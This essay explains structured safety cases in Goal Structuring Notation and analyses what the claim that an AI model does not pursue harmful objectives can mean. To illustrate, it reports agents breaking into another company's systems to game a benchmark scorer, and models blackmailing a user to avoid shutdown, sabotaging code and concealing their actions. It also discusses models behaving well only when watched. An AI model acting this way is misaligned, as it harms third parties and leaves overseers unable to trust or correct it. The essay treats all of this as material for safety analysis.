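# Claims about an AI model's dispositions as goals in structured safety arguments

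## Goals, sub-goals and evidence in a structured safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases in defence, transport, nuclear power and medical devices, usually so that a regulator or an independent assessor can decide whether to accept the system. They start with one broad claim, divide it into narrower claims, and support those with test reports, analyses and inspection records. When the system is an AI model, one of the narrower claims may be about the model's dispositions, for example that it does not pursue harmful objectives. Such a claim covers situations that nobody has observed, and some that will never arise. One view is that the author of the safety case should break this claim into sub-goals that together guarantee it. Another is that only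 converging evidence, open to later revision, can support it. A third is that the system's safety should not depend on the claim at all.

### What the notation draws

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, drawing partly on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Until then, engineers had relied almost entirely on narrative text. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the university's account of the research and its uptake in industry, reports that this led to arguments that were poorly structured, unclear and hard to follow.

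The reference document is the *Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Community Standard Version 3* (2021) by the Assurance Case Working Group, a volunteer group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Version 3 still appears to be current. Adelard, which sells a GSN editor, lists it as the latest version on its page *Goal structuring notation*. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable model of the notation revised in January 2026, also uses Version 3.

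The standard treats a safety case as one kind of assurance case, which is "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The application and environment matter because an argument that a machine is safe in one factory may not hold in another. The notation has six main elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author puts in it | Example |
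|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate within the plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of the reasoning between a goal and its sub-goals | Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Inspection report |
| Context | Rounded box | Background that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | The list of identified operating hazards |
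| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing this claim or this approach | The relevant industry standard permits the approach |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. A "SupportedBy" arrow, with a solid head, runs from a goal down to the sub-goals or solutions that support it, sometimes through a strategy. An "InContextOf" arrow, with a hollow head, attaches a context, assumption or justification. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

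The standard's running example is a fictional factory press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within the plant. One strategy is to give each identified operating hazard its own sub-goal, such as "Hazard of 'Operator Hands Trapped by Press Drive Machinery' is sufficiently mitigated". Under this sub-goal is a claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Under that is a claim that the design gives adequate protection, which an inspection report supports. Another claim at the same level, that the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage, has no evidence yet, and a note in the diagram marks it as needing more explanation.

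An author should be able to delete every strategy from such a diagram without changing the argument's logic, because that logic depends on the goals.

### Why a goal has to be true or false

Each goal contains a single proposition, written as a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the standard's glossary defines a claim as something its author puts forward as "a true or false statement". Goals take this form because the arrow from a goal to its sub-goals joins a conclusion to its premises, and only something that can be true can be a conclusion or a premise. "Fault tree for hazard H1" names a document and cannot be true or false, so it belongs in a circle. The goal directly above it should state what the document establishes, such as a failure rate for that hazard.

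The rule also gives a reviewer a definite claim to challenge. For the same reason, the Assurance Case Working Group asks for one claim per box. "The design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" should be split into two goals, because the design could accommodate one kind of fault but not the other.

A sentence can have the right grammar and still fail to make a definite claim. The standard's example is "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", which has at least five correct interpretations. Words like "normal", "effective" and "appropriate" need a context element that defines them in terms somebody could check, and authors should ask whether they can justify an "all" or an "any". The exception is "safe" in a top goal, which may be left undefined on the ground that the argument underneath spells out what it means. However, a thin argument can then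 leave the goal meaning no more than the available evidence happens to support.

### How strongly sub-goals must support a goal

Under the standard's binding definitions, an author who draws two sub-goals under a goal asserts that the truth of both is "sufficient to establish" the truth of the goal. Taken literally, this means that the goal must be true if both sub-goals are. But the Working Group does not vouch for an argument just because it is drawn in GSN, and it leaves readers to judge whether the support is adequate. Its guidance for reviewers states that "assurance arguments are generally inductive" and that nobody can establish the conclusion with certainty.

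The two positions are compatible if "sufficient" means enough to satisfy a reasonable reader, but not if it means enough to rule out error. The Working Group does not specify which meaning it intends or set a probability that the support must reach.

A step is deductive if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the controller on a gas line signals the shutoff valve within half a second of a leak, and the valve closes within one and a half seconds of the signal. Then the valve must close within two seconds of the leak. Sub-goals that guarantee their goal in this way are jointly sufficient.

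A step is inductive if the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For example, one might infer that a valve will close in time in service because it did so in all 500 bench tests. Even if every test result is accurate, the valve could still stick because of grit in a pipe that the test bench didn't have. Such support is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable now but new information could overturn it without any premise proving false.

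Most real arguments mix deductive and inductive steps. Adding the two delays is a deductive step, but the delays themselves come from tests, so an inductive step remains lower down. An author can also make an inductive step deductive by adding a premise. "The engineers have eliminated every hazard on the list" does not by itself guarantee that the system has no hazards left, but it does if the author adds that the list is complete. The standard's own illustration attaches that premise to the strategy as an assumption. The doubt is then about the assumption, which has no support in the argument. Some safety engineers nonetheless want every step between goals to be deductive, because a reviewer can then at least see where the doubt is.

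The Working Group gives reviewers a set of questions to ask about inductive steps, including questions about coverage, dependency and relevance. Coverage matters because evidence about some of the hazards does not settle a claim about all of them. Dependency matters because two analyses that look independent may share the same flawed model of the system. Relevance matters because a reviewer may learn little about the current version of a piece of software from test results for an earlier one. This will matter a good deal for AI models, because developers replace them often.

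An author can also argue separately for trusting a particular link or document. GSN marks the place with a small solid square, called an "assurance claim point". In the standard's example of an insulin pump, the design documents might not describe the pump in use, because a patient might have altered it. The separate argument is that there are no reports of patients tampering with pumps, and that the pump's own consistency checks would probably reveal any tampering.

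### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. NCC Group (2024), a security and assurance company, calls defeaters "reasons for doubting" in a set of slides. The two main kinds of defeater differ in what they attack.

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. If the safety case contains the goal "Failure Mode X has never occurred", an incident report describing an occurrence of failure mode X rebuts it. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the inference between claims without contradicting the claims themselves. In the standard's example, a vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour, and someone concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the road turns out to be private, the vehicle's speed no longer supports that conclusion.

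An inference can be undercut only if its premises do not guarantee its conclusion. The Assurance Case Working Group accepts that a sufficiently determined reviewer could in theory undercut any inductive step, and advises using judgment to avoid pursuing "an unattainable deductive argument".

Version 3 of the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) added the dialectic extension, a set of symbols for challenging an argument. Its summary of changes links the extension to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft. A dashed arrow with an open head represents a challenge. It runs from a goal, for a counter-argument, or from a solution, for counter-evidence, to whatever it disputes. A cross over an element or an arrow marks it as defeated.

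A reviewer rebuts a claim by pointing the dashed arrow at the goal, and undercuts an inference by pointing it at the SupportedBy arrow. When several sub-goals support one goal together, the notation treats their arrows as one indivisible inference, but a challenge cannot point at several arrows at once. The reviewer therefore has to challenge the strategy between the goal and its sub-goals, inserting one first if the argument lacks it.

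The chapter on reviewing arguments uses "rebuttal" for a challenge to a claim and "undercutting" for a challenge to an inference. In the chapter on the dialectic extension, "rebuttal" is a challenge from a supported argument and "undercutting" is one from additional facts, whatever either of them attacks. The Working Group acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote and promises to fix it in the next version. The distinction by target is more useful because the repair depends on what is wrong. A false claim has to be removed, whereas a broken inference may need only a further premise or better evidence.

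A challenge can itself be challenged, and if the second challenge succeeds, the original claim is reinstated. Experts must judge how much an undefeated challenge weakens the rest of the argument. The standard describes a goal supported by three sub-goals, which concern the product, the process and experience in the field. If a challenge defeats the field evidence, the goal may still hold with weaker support, which is possible only if support comes in degrees. If all three sub-goals were needed to guarantee the goal, losing any one would remove the guarantee.

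### The running example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, M, for research and coding. M runs commands, edits files and sends messages, taking about 10 million such actions a year. The top goal of the safety case is that using M in this way is acceptably safe. The company could support this goal in part with a sub-goal about safeguards, such as "Monitoring stops dangerous actions in time". Another sub-goal is "M does not pursue harmful objectives".

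That sub-goal is about propensity, M's tendency to behave in a certain way, rather than capability, which is what M can do. M might be able to write excellent malware but have almost no tendency to write any. A disposition is the broader notion, a property that concerns how a thing would behave under certain conditions, whether or not they ever arise. For example, a 13-amp fuse is disposed to blow under a large enough current even if it is never put in a circuit.

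The sub-goal about the model's disposition and the claim "the valve closes within two seconds" both have the grammar that GSN requires. Both also go beyond what has been observed, since the valve claim covers future closures and closing on a signal is itself a disposition. They differ in how much the engineer can specify beforehand.

A sensor and a clock can show whether the valve closed in time on any particular occasion. The conditions that matter are fairly few (pressure, temperature, wear, the fluid in the pipe), and the author can state the range of each in a context element. An engineer can reproduce the extremes on a test bench. The physics of the spring and the seal also gives some reason to expect that a valve that works at both ends of the temperature range will work in the middle.

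The first difficulty with the claim about M is that an objective cannot be measured directly, and actions are an uncertain guide to it. If M deletes a log file, it may be hiding something or clumsily freeing disk space. M might also have a harmful objective but do only useful work for months because it has had no occasion to act on that objective. So a single action rarely settles the claim about M the way one slow closure settles the claim about the valve.

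The conditions are also harder to list. Almost anything in the text M reads might affect what it does next, including a comment in a file or a sign that it is being tested. A suite of 10,000 test scenarios would provide only one for every thousand actions in the year, and there is no obvious scale, like temperature, on which the untested situations would fall between the tested ones.

Both kinds of defeater apply here. A record of M knowingly working toward a harmful end would rebut the sub-goal. Discovering that all the tests used an earlier version of M would undercut the inference from the tests, but M might still be harmless.

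The author has to say what the sub-goal asserts before either kind of challenge can be useful. "Does not" might refer to last year's logs, to every situation M will meet in this company, or to situations that will never occur. The sub-goal has at least six possible meanings, and ample evidence for one may be nearly worthless for another.

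## Six things the goal "the model does not pursue harmful objectives" can assert

Five of the six meanings concern what M does, so the company needs a way to recognize the pursuit of a harmful objective from M's behavior. Suppose it lists actions that count as violations, such as deleting safety records or sending customer data to a stranger. Let V(s) mean that M commits a violation in situation s. The safety case should include the list of violations and the items in the last column below as GSN context elements.

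| Reading | In plain words | In notation | What the context must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | M committed no violation in the tested situations | Not V(s), for every s in T | T, the tested situations, and the version of M |
| Universal | M will commit no violation in any situation that arises in use | Not V(s), for every s in U | U, meaning the use and how long it lasts |
| Counterfactual | M would commit no violation in any situation in a set S, including situations that never arise | If s arose, then not V(s), for every s in S | S |
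| Rate | The probability of a violation per action is at most ε | P(V) ≤ ε, over D | ε and D, the deployment distribution |
| Dispositional | M tends not to commit violations under normal conditions, with exceptions | Normally, if N(s), then not V(s) | N, the conditions that count as normal |
| Mechanism | No harmful objective inside M steers its choices | There is no g such that g is a harmful objective and g steers M | "Harmful", "objective" and "steers" |

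### What would make each reading true or false

The record reading is true if the test logs contain no violations, and a single violation refutes it. A reviewer has to trust the logs and whoever scored them, but does not have to accept any prediction. The context should include a date because records become outdated. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report in late October that relied largely on evidence up to August 20. A clean record can also miss failures. During limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

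The universal reading is a prediction that M will not pursue a harmful objective in any of the roughly 10 million actions it takes in the year. One violation refutes it immediately, but nobody can confirm it until the year is over. The context has to specify what M is used for, because moving M from research to payroll would change the situations it encounters.

The counterfactual reading is true if M would not commit a violation in any situation in S, whether or not that situation ever comes up. Models' outputs are usually partly random, so M might handle the same situation well in one run and badly in another. "Would not" therefore has to mean that no run in that situation would contain a violation.

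Researchers can refute the counterfactual reading by building a scenario from S and running M in it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. A year earlier, the same researchers had reported experimental scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. If M had done this, the counterfactual reading would be false for any S that contains the scenario, even if nothing like it ever happens at the company. The safety argument's author may have good reason to leave far-fetched scenarios out of S, but readers should be able to see that they are missing.

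A single violation does not refute the rate reading. Suppose ε is one in a million, M's true rate is exactly ε, and violations are independent. The chance of at least one violation in the first week is then about one in six. Ten violations in the year would be the expected number, and a hundred would be strong evidence against the claim.

The dispositional reading, too, can be true despite exceptions. Only a pattern of violations under normal conditions refutes it, so the author should define "normal" before looking at the violations. Otherwise the author can excuse each one by calling its circumstances unusual. In coding work, for example, it is surely normal for an agent to receive a task that it cannot complete, and a definition that left out such tasks would make the claim much easier to defend but much less useful.

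The mechanism reading is a claim about M's internal workings. A harmful objective inside M that steered its choices would refute the claim even if M had never committed a violation, although it is hard to know how to find such an objective or show that there is none. The author also has to decide whether to count objectives that M picks up from its input. If M reads a harmful instruction planted in a file and spends the next hour carrying it out, a harmful objective is steering M, but it came from the file and may be gone when the session ends.

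### Which readings follow from which

Only the counterfactual reading entails any of the others, and only if S is wide enough. If it is true and S contains every tested situation, M committed no violations in testing. If S contains everything that could arise in use, the universal reading is also true and the rate of violations is zero. If S contains all the normal conditions, M would never commit a violation under them, which is enough for the dispositional reading if a tendency is just a pattern in what M would do. Many philosophers reject that assumption.

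Every other entailment fails, as the table below shows with seven imaginary versions of M. In the table, ε is one in a million, and S covers all the tests and everything that could arise in use. If a row has "true" under one reading and "false" under another, the first reading does not entail the second.

| Imaginary version of M | Record | Universal | Counterfactual | Rate | Dispositional | Mechanism |
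|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: it has no harmful objective but deletes safety records whenever the disk fills up, which happens often, including in tests | False | False | False | False | False | True |
| Restrained: it has a harmful objective but never acts on it under monitoring, and monitoring covers all of S | True | True | True | True | True | False |
| Untempted: it would steal any master password it found, but no test contained one, none turns up this year, and the chance is one in 100 million per action | True | True | False | True | False | False |
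| Confused: one action in 1,000 involves a badly labeled folder, and in a tenth of those M deletes safety records by mistake; the tests and the "normal" conditions include only good labels | True | False | False | False | True | True |
| Tripped: it misunderstood one contrived test and committed a violation, in conditions that never occur in use | False | True | False | True | True | True |
| Slipping: it makes a harmful mistake at random once in a million actions, and none of these fell within the tests | True | False | False | True | True | True |
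| Lucky: it would delete 10,000 records by mistake in a kind of outage that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and this year there is no outage | True | True | False | False | True | True |

The slipping version matters most in practice, because a rate of one violation per million actions sounds like "never" but means ten expected violations in a year of 10 million actions. If violations are independent, the chance of a year without any is about one in 22,000. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, the company would need a rate of about one in a billion.

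The expected number is ten whether or not the violations are independent, but the pattern can differ a great deal. They might arrive one at a time, or there might be a 1% chance of a thousand at once. A company could correct ten separate mistakes as they came, whereas a thousand in an afternoon might do their damage before anyone noticed. The lucky version has violations of the second sort. Its average rate is one in 100,000, ten times the limit, but in 99 years out of 100 its logs would be clean. (If the company defined the rate as the share of this year's actions that turned out to be violations, the universal reading would entail a rate of zero. But then the claim would no longer be about probability.)

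The careless and restrained versions together show that the mechanism reading neither entails nor follows from any of the others. This result depends on the company defining violations by a list of forbidden actions. If it instead counted an action as a violation only when a harmful objective steered it, the careless version would have committed none, and the mechanism reading would entail the other five almost by definition. But nobody could score a test under that definition without first knowing M's objectives, whereas a tester can apply the cruder list of forbidden actions.

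### Not disposed to, or disposed not to

"M is not disposed to pursue harmful objectives" means that M lacks a disposition to pursue them, while "M is disposed not to pursue harmful objectives" means that M has a disposition to avoid them. The first can be true without the second, just as a fair coin is not disposed to land heads but is not disposed to avoid heads either. English speakers tend to blur the two claims, since "I don't want to go" usually means that the speaker wants to stay away.

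A version of M might do whatever the most recent instruction requires. In ordinary work, it would harm nobody and would not be disposed to pursue harmful objectives. But it would not be disposed to resist them either, so it would sabotage a rival's project if someone told it to.

The two claims also need different evidence. Months of incident-free logs from ordinary work give some support to the claim that M has no harmful leaning. They show little about whether M would resist doing harm, because nothing in that work pushed M toward it. To test resistance, the company would have to give M reasons and opportunities to do harm and see whether it holds back. The dispositional reading makes the stronger claim, since "tends not to" means that M is disposed not to. The mechanism reading, even if true, may support only the weaker claim, because a model with no harmful objective of its own might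 have nothing in it that would resist somebody else's.

Being disposed not to do something normally rules out being disposed to do it, but only under the same conditions. M might reliably refuse when a user asks it outright to break into a server, but reliably break into one when that is the only way to finish a task.

### Harmful ends and harmful means

The goal "the model does not pursue harmful objectives" clearly excludes harmful ends, such as selling customer data. It may or may not exclude harmful steps toward a harmless end, as when the model uses a colleague's password to get the figures for a report due on Friday.

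An incident in July 2026 shows why this matters. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an outside account of what the agents did and why, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

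OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way, a flaw that the benchmark's designers estimate affects 30 to 40% of its target programs. The agents were looking for a way to get a passing score regardless. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

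The evidence for this includes the agents' written reasoning and their situation. They already had a general way to produce the expected answers, so stolen answer keys would have been of little use. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and this was the remaining obstacle. One leading agent apparently lost interest in the attack when the attack revealed no connection to the benchmark's own systems, although its transcript ends soon afterward and it may have run out of budget.

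The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and used AI agents to do most of the reading. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and warns that its account of the reasoning in the transcripts may therefore be too charitable. METR also could not rule out that the readers had deliberately misled it. The finding about motive is therefore plausible but well short of proven.

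If it is right, the agents' final goal was a passing score, which does little harm in itself, and they attacked another company to get it. Whether they "pursued a harmful objective" depends on whether intermediate objectives count. Getting into Hugging Face's systems was also an objective, and it guided what hundreds of agents did for a day or so. An author who counts only final goals could claim that these agents had no harmful objectives, despite the attack.

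The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in. Under those conditions, most of them were not disposed to refrain from an action they could tell was wrong.

If the list of violations includes break-ins, the incident makes the record reading false for the models involved, and the counterfactual reading false for any S that includes conditions like these. It also refutes the universal reading if the developer's own testing counts as use. An author might say that it doesn't, but the incident damaged a real company. The incident doesn't give a rate of violations, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR analyzed only those that had used the message board. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have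 done something worse in other circumstances.

Harmful ends and harmful means need different tests. A model with a harmful end may act on it whenever it sees a good opportunity, even when its assigned work is going smoothly. A model with harmless ends but few limits on its means is most dangerous when something obstructs its goal. A test suite of tasks that M can complete honestly would give this second kind of model few occasions to misbehave.

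### What it takes for a model to have a goal

Even "a passing score" may not describe the agents' goal. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Their goal might have been to pass their own tests, to find a method that would let any agent pass, or to help their peers. These goals lead to the same action most of the time, and people who study goals in AI systems disagree about what would determine which one an agent has.

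On behavioral accounts, whether an agent has a goal depends on what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. A mouse in a maze that always takes the single best path to the cheese is maximally goal-directed toward the cheese, while a mouse that wanders at random is minimally so.

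The definition can't be used to tell whether an agent has a goal when the agent's choices don't affect that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, no path is better than any other, so wandering is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. They consider these technical problems that better definitions could fix. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, first measure what an agent can do and then compare its behavior with the best it could manage. But an AI company can create the problem by accident. If its safeguards block every route to some harmful goal, M's choices can't advance that goal, and watching M reveals nothing about whether M has it.

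The harder problem is what Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity. Suppose one goal is a list of conditions the agent is trying to bring about, p₁ to pₙ, and a second goal adds one more, pₙ₊₁. The agent's behavior distinguishes the two goals only in situations where the extra condition makes a difference. In a safety case, that condition may be the only one at issue. For example, an agent with the goal "finish the task" behaves the same as one with the goal "finish the task without harming anyone" until harm becomes the easiest way to finish.

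Mechanistic accounts instead use the model's internals. Xu and Rivera train classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes an input. They compare activations from training with sparse and dense loss functions, which score a model's errors during training, and assume that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness. This method doesn't require working out what an ideal agent would do. But the classifier has to generalize from examples of goal-directed systems that somebody chose, and it faces the same problem of telling a goal from a slightly more detailed one.

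Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They add that the mathematics becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as the agents in the July incident did.

Their arguments show that any verdict about goals depends on which candidate goals and which model of the environment the investigator started with, but not that all verdicts are equally good. "The agents wanted to understand the scorer" and "the agents wanted answer keys" imply different things about what the agents would look for once inside, and one fits the transcripts better. A safety case could also state the candidate goals and the model of the environment in a context element, as with any other term that needs defining.

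The dispute matters most for the mechanism reading. If the restrained version of M would hold back in every possible situation, monitored or not, then it has no harmful goal on a purely behavioral account, but it could still have one on a mechanistic account. The question doesn't arise for the other five readings as long as the company sticks to a list of violations.

### How published documents word the claim

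*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses three of the six readings in a single argument. It defines an alignment safety case as an argument that a system will not autonomously pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, despite being able to. This is closest to the universal reading, and "courses of action" covers harmful means as well as harmful ends. In the next paragraph, the claim is that the system "does not have misaligned goals that might result in egregious harm", which is the mechanism reading.

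The argument itself concerns a rate. The developer trains the model through debates between AI systems that a human judges. Buhl and colleagues then ask the developer to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the model close to the best possible play.
- A model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past ε during deployment.
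- The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

The claim about outcomes is essential because ε limits only how often errors happen, not how bad they are. The sketch therefore applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot do much damage. If ρ is the most damage a single decision can do and k is the delay before retraining can correct the model, ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if each of M's actions could cost at most $2,000 and the company retrained it every 1,000 actions, at most $2 million would be at risk between corrections. In a high-stakes setting, where one action could be catastrophic, the developer would need something closer to the universal or counterfactual reading.

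Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in not having to define "scheming", which they describe as a fuzzy notion. They think nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, because several of the techniques it needs don't exist.

Anthropic puts more weight on goals. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The first half is a mechanism claim, but its three adjectives narrow it, so a harmful goal that M pursued only fitfully might not count against it. The second half is an admission that the model sometimes behaves badly in particular contexts. Anthropic made a similar distinction between ends and means in April 2026, when it assessed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. It did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals" of a kind that would raise the main risks it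 was tracking. But it had observed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they did.

Overall, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Like the rate reading, this conclusion allows for failure, but it has no ε. It also concerns the consequences of M's actions as well as its tendencies, so a company could lower the risk by improving its safeguards without changing the model.

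A conclusion in this form can change by degrees. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither term has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell how large the change was or how many more incidents would change the estimate again.

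In July 2026, OpenAI used the phrase "unwanted actions", which includes harmful means and applies without anyone identifying a goal. The phrase is also very broad, since a user may not want an action that harms nobody. A month later, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to its statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. "Alignment" here could have any of the six meanings. For example, more test results without a violation would extend the model's record but would do little to show that no harmful objective steers it.

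## Why a disposition is not the same as a list of if-then statements

Most philosophers now reject the simple conditional analysis, the idea that a disposition is nothing more than a set of facts about what a thing would do in various situations. This matters for an author who chooses the dispositional reading, on which M tends not to commit violations under normal conditions. The obvious way to divide that claim is into sub-goals, one for each kind of situation: if M finds a password, it doesn't use it; if M can't finish a task, it reports the failure; and so on. These sub-goals would be enough if the simple conditional analysis were correct.

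### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives a standard formulation: a thing is disposed at a given time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at that time. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck.

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who imagined a wire connected to a machine called an "electro-fink". A live wire is disposed to carry current when a conductor touches it, and the matching if-then statement is "if a conductor touches the wire, current flows". In one mode, the wire is dead, but the machine makes it live the instant a conductor touches it, so the statement is true although the wire lacks the disposition. In the other mode, the wire is live, but the machine cuts the power at the instant of contact, so the wire has the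 disposition and the statement is false. Schrenk (2010) points out in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the truth of the statement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition. A disposition that would vanish when tested is called finkish.

One objection is that if the machine takes any time to cut the power, a little current flows first, and if it takes no time, the example is physically unrealistic. Lewis replies that some responses take a while. Electrocution, for example, requires a certain current for a certain period, and an ordinary fast circuit breaker can stop it partway.

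Another objection is that the wire and machine together have a more complicated disposition, which we misdescribe by looking at only part of it. Lewis answers with a sorcerer who likes a particular glass and has resolved to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck. But the sorcerer has done nothing to it yet, and it is physically identical to the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. He assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things with the same internal makeup, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions.

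A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but it won't kill someone who has taken the antidote. Mark Johnston says the antidote masks the disposition, while Alexander Bird calls all such cases antidotes. *Unfinkable dispositions* explains that an antidote, unlike a fink, leaves the property underlying the disposition in place and interferes with the process that follows. Lewis doubts that masks refute the if-then analysis, because one can rewrite the stimulus as "swallowed without the antidote". He suspects the disagreement is only about how to specify the stimulus.

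A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In an example that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a Styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but not by the process that usually breaks fragile things. Lewis doesn't use the word "mimic" and isn't sure whether the dish counts as fragile. He thinks the answer depends on whether the concept of fragility requires a particular route from stimulus to response. Some concepts don't require one, since everyone calls HIV a lethal virus even though it kills mostly by leaving its victims open to other infections.

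Defenders of the simple conditional analysis include Choi and Gundersen. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both of their defenses fail for similar reasons.

### The same cases in an AI model

The closest thing to a fink for a model is further training. Suppose M is disposed to copy the whole customer database whenever it gets access, a little each day for a week. The company retrains M every night on that day's logs, and the first night's training removes the disposition. M was disposed to steal the database but would never finish copying it. This is like Lewis's circuit breaker, because the theft takes long enough for something to interrupt it. Retraining would come too late to stop a violation that takes only one action, such as deleting a record.

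The comparison also assumes that M is still the same model after retraining. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. On that view, the company has replaced M rather than changed its disposition, much as someone might swap the glass for a steel cup while the hammer is falling.

A system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text, can mask a disposition. The developer might use it to forbid M from touching the payroll folder, and M might obey, even though the weights (the numbers set by training) still contain whatever would lead M to alter the payroll without that instruction. The comparison with masking works well if "M" means the weights, but not if it means the whole deployed system, because the prompt is then part of M and doesn't mask anything.

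Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which turns a sequence of text fragments into a score for each possible next one, and treat prompts and filters as background conditions. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, they would say that the model still had the general ability to produce such outputs, but that the model and filter together did not. They suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all evaluations. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. A hard shake may still break the glass, so anyone measuring fragility should specify whether they are measuring the glass alone or the glass in its box.

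The comparison with an antidote is imperfect, because a system prompt reaches M through the same channel as the rest of M's input. Unlike an antidote, the prompt can be disputed by text in a user's message or a planted file.

A model that behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching resembles a mimic. It gives the same responses as a model that is disposed not to do harm, but for a different reason. In the Styrofoam story, the person who tears up the dish is outside the dish, whereas the model's tendency to behave well when watched is inside the model. The model therefore does have a disposition to behave well when it believes it is being watched. It is a mistake to treat this as the broader disposition to behave well.

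Whether the reason for M's good behavior matters depends on the safety argument. If monitoring will cover everything M does, and M will keep believing that it does, the company may not care why M behaves well. But if the argument uses good behavior in tests to support a claim about unmonitored work, the reason matters a great deal. The author can at least separate the two claims by including M's belief in the stimulus, as in "M does not use passwords it finds, even when it believes nobody will know".

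### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps the if-then form but adds a requirement about the object's intrinsic properties. On his revised analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t that meets this condition. If x underwent s at t and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r, and B would be all of the cause that lies within x.

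The requirement that x keep B deals with finks, because current would flow if the live wire stayed live when the conductor touched it. The requirement that B help cause the response rules out irrelevant properties, such as the color of a glass. B must also be the complete internal cause. Otherwise, a glass with half of what it needs to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

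Lewis rejects a simpler repair, on which everything inside the glass stays the same when it is struck. Such a glass couldn't bend or carry a shock wave, so it wouldn't break. This problem is easier to avoid with models, because the weights stay fixed in an ordinary run while the activations change. If B is a feature of the weights, testers can hold it constant by running a frozen copy. This deals with finks due to retraining, but not with masks.

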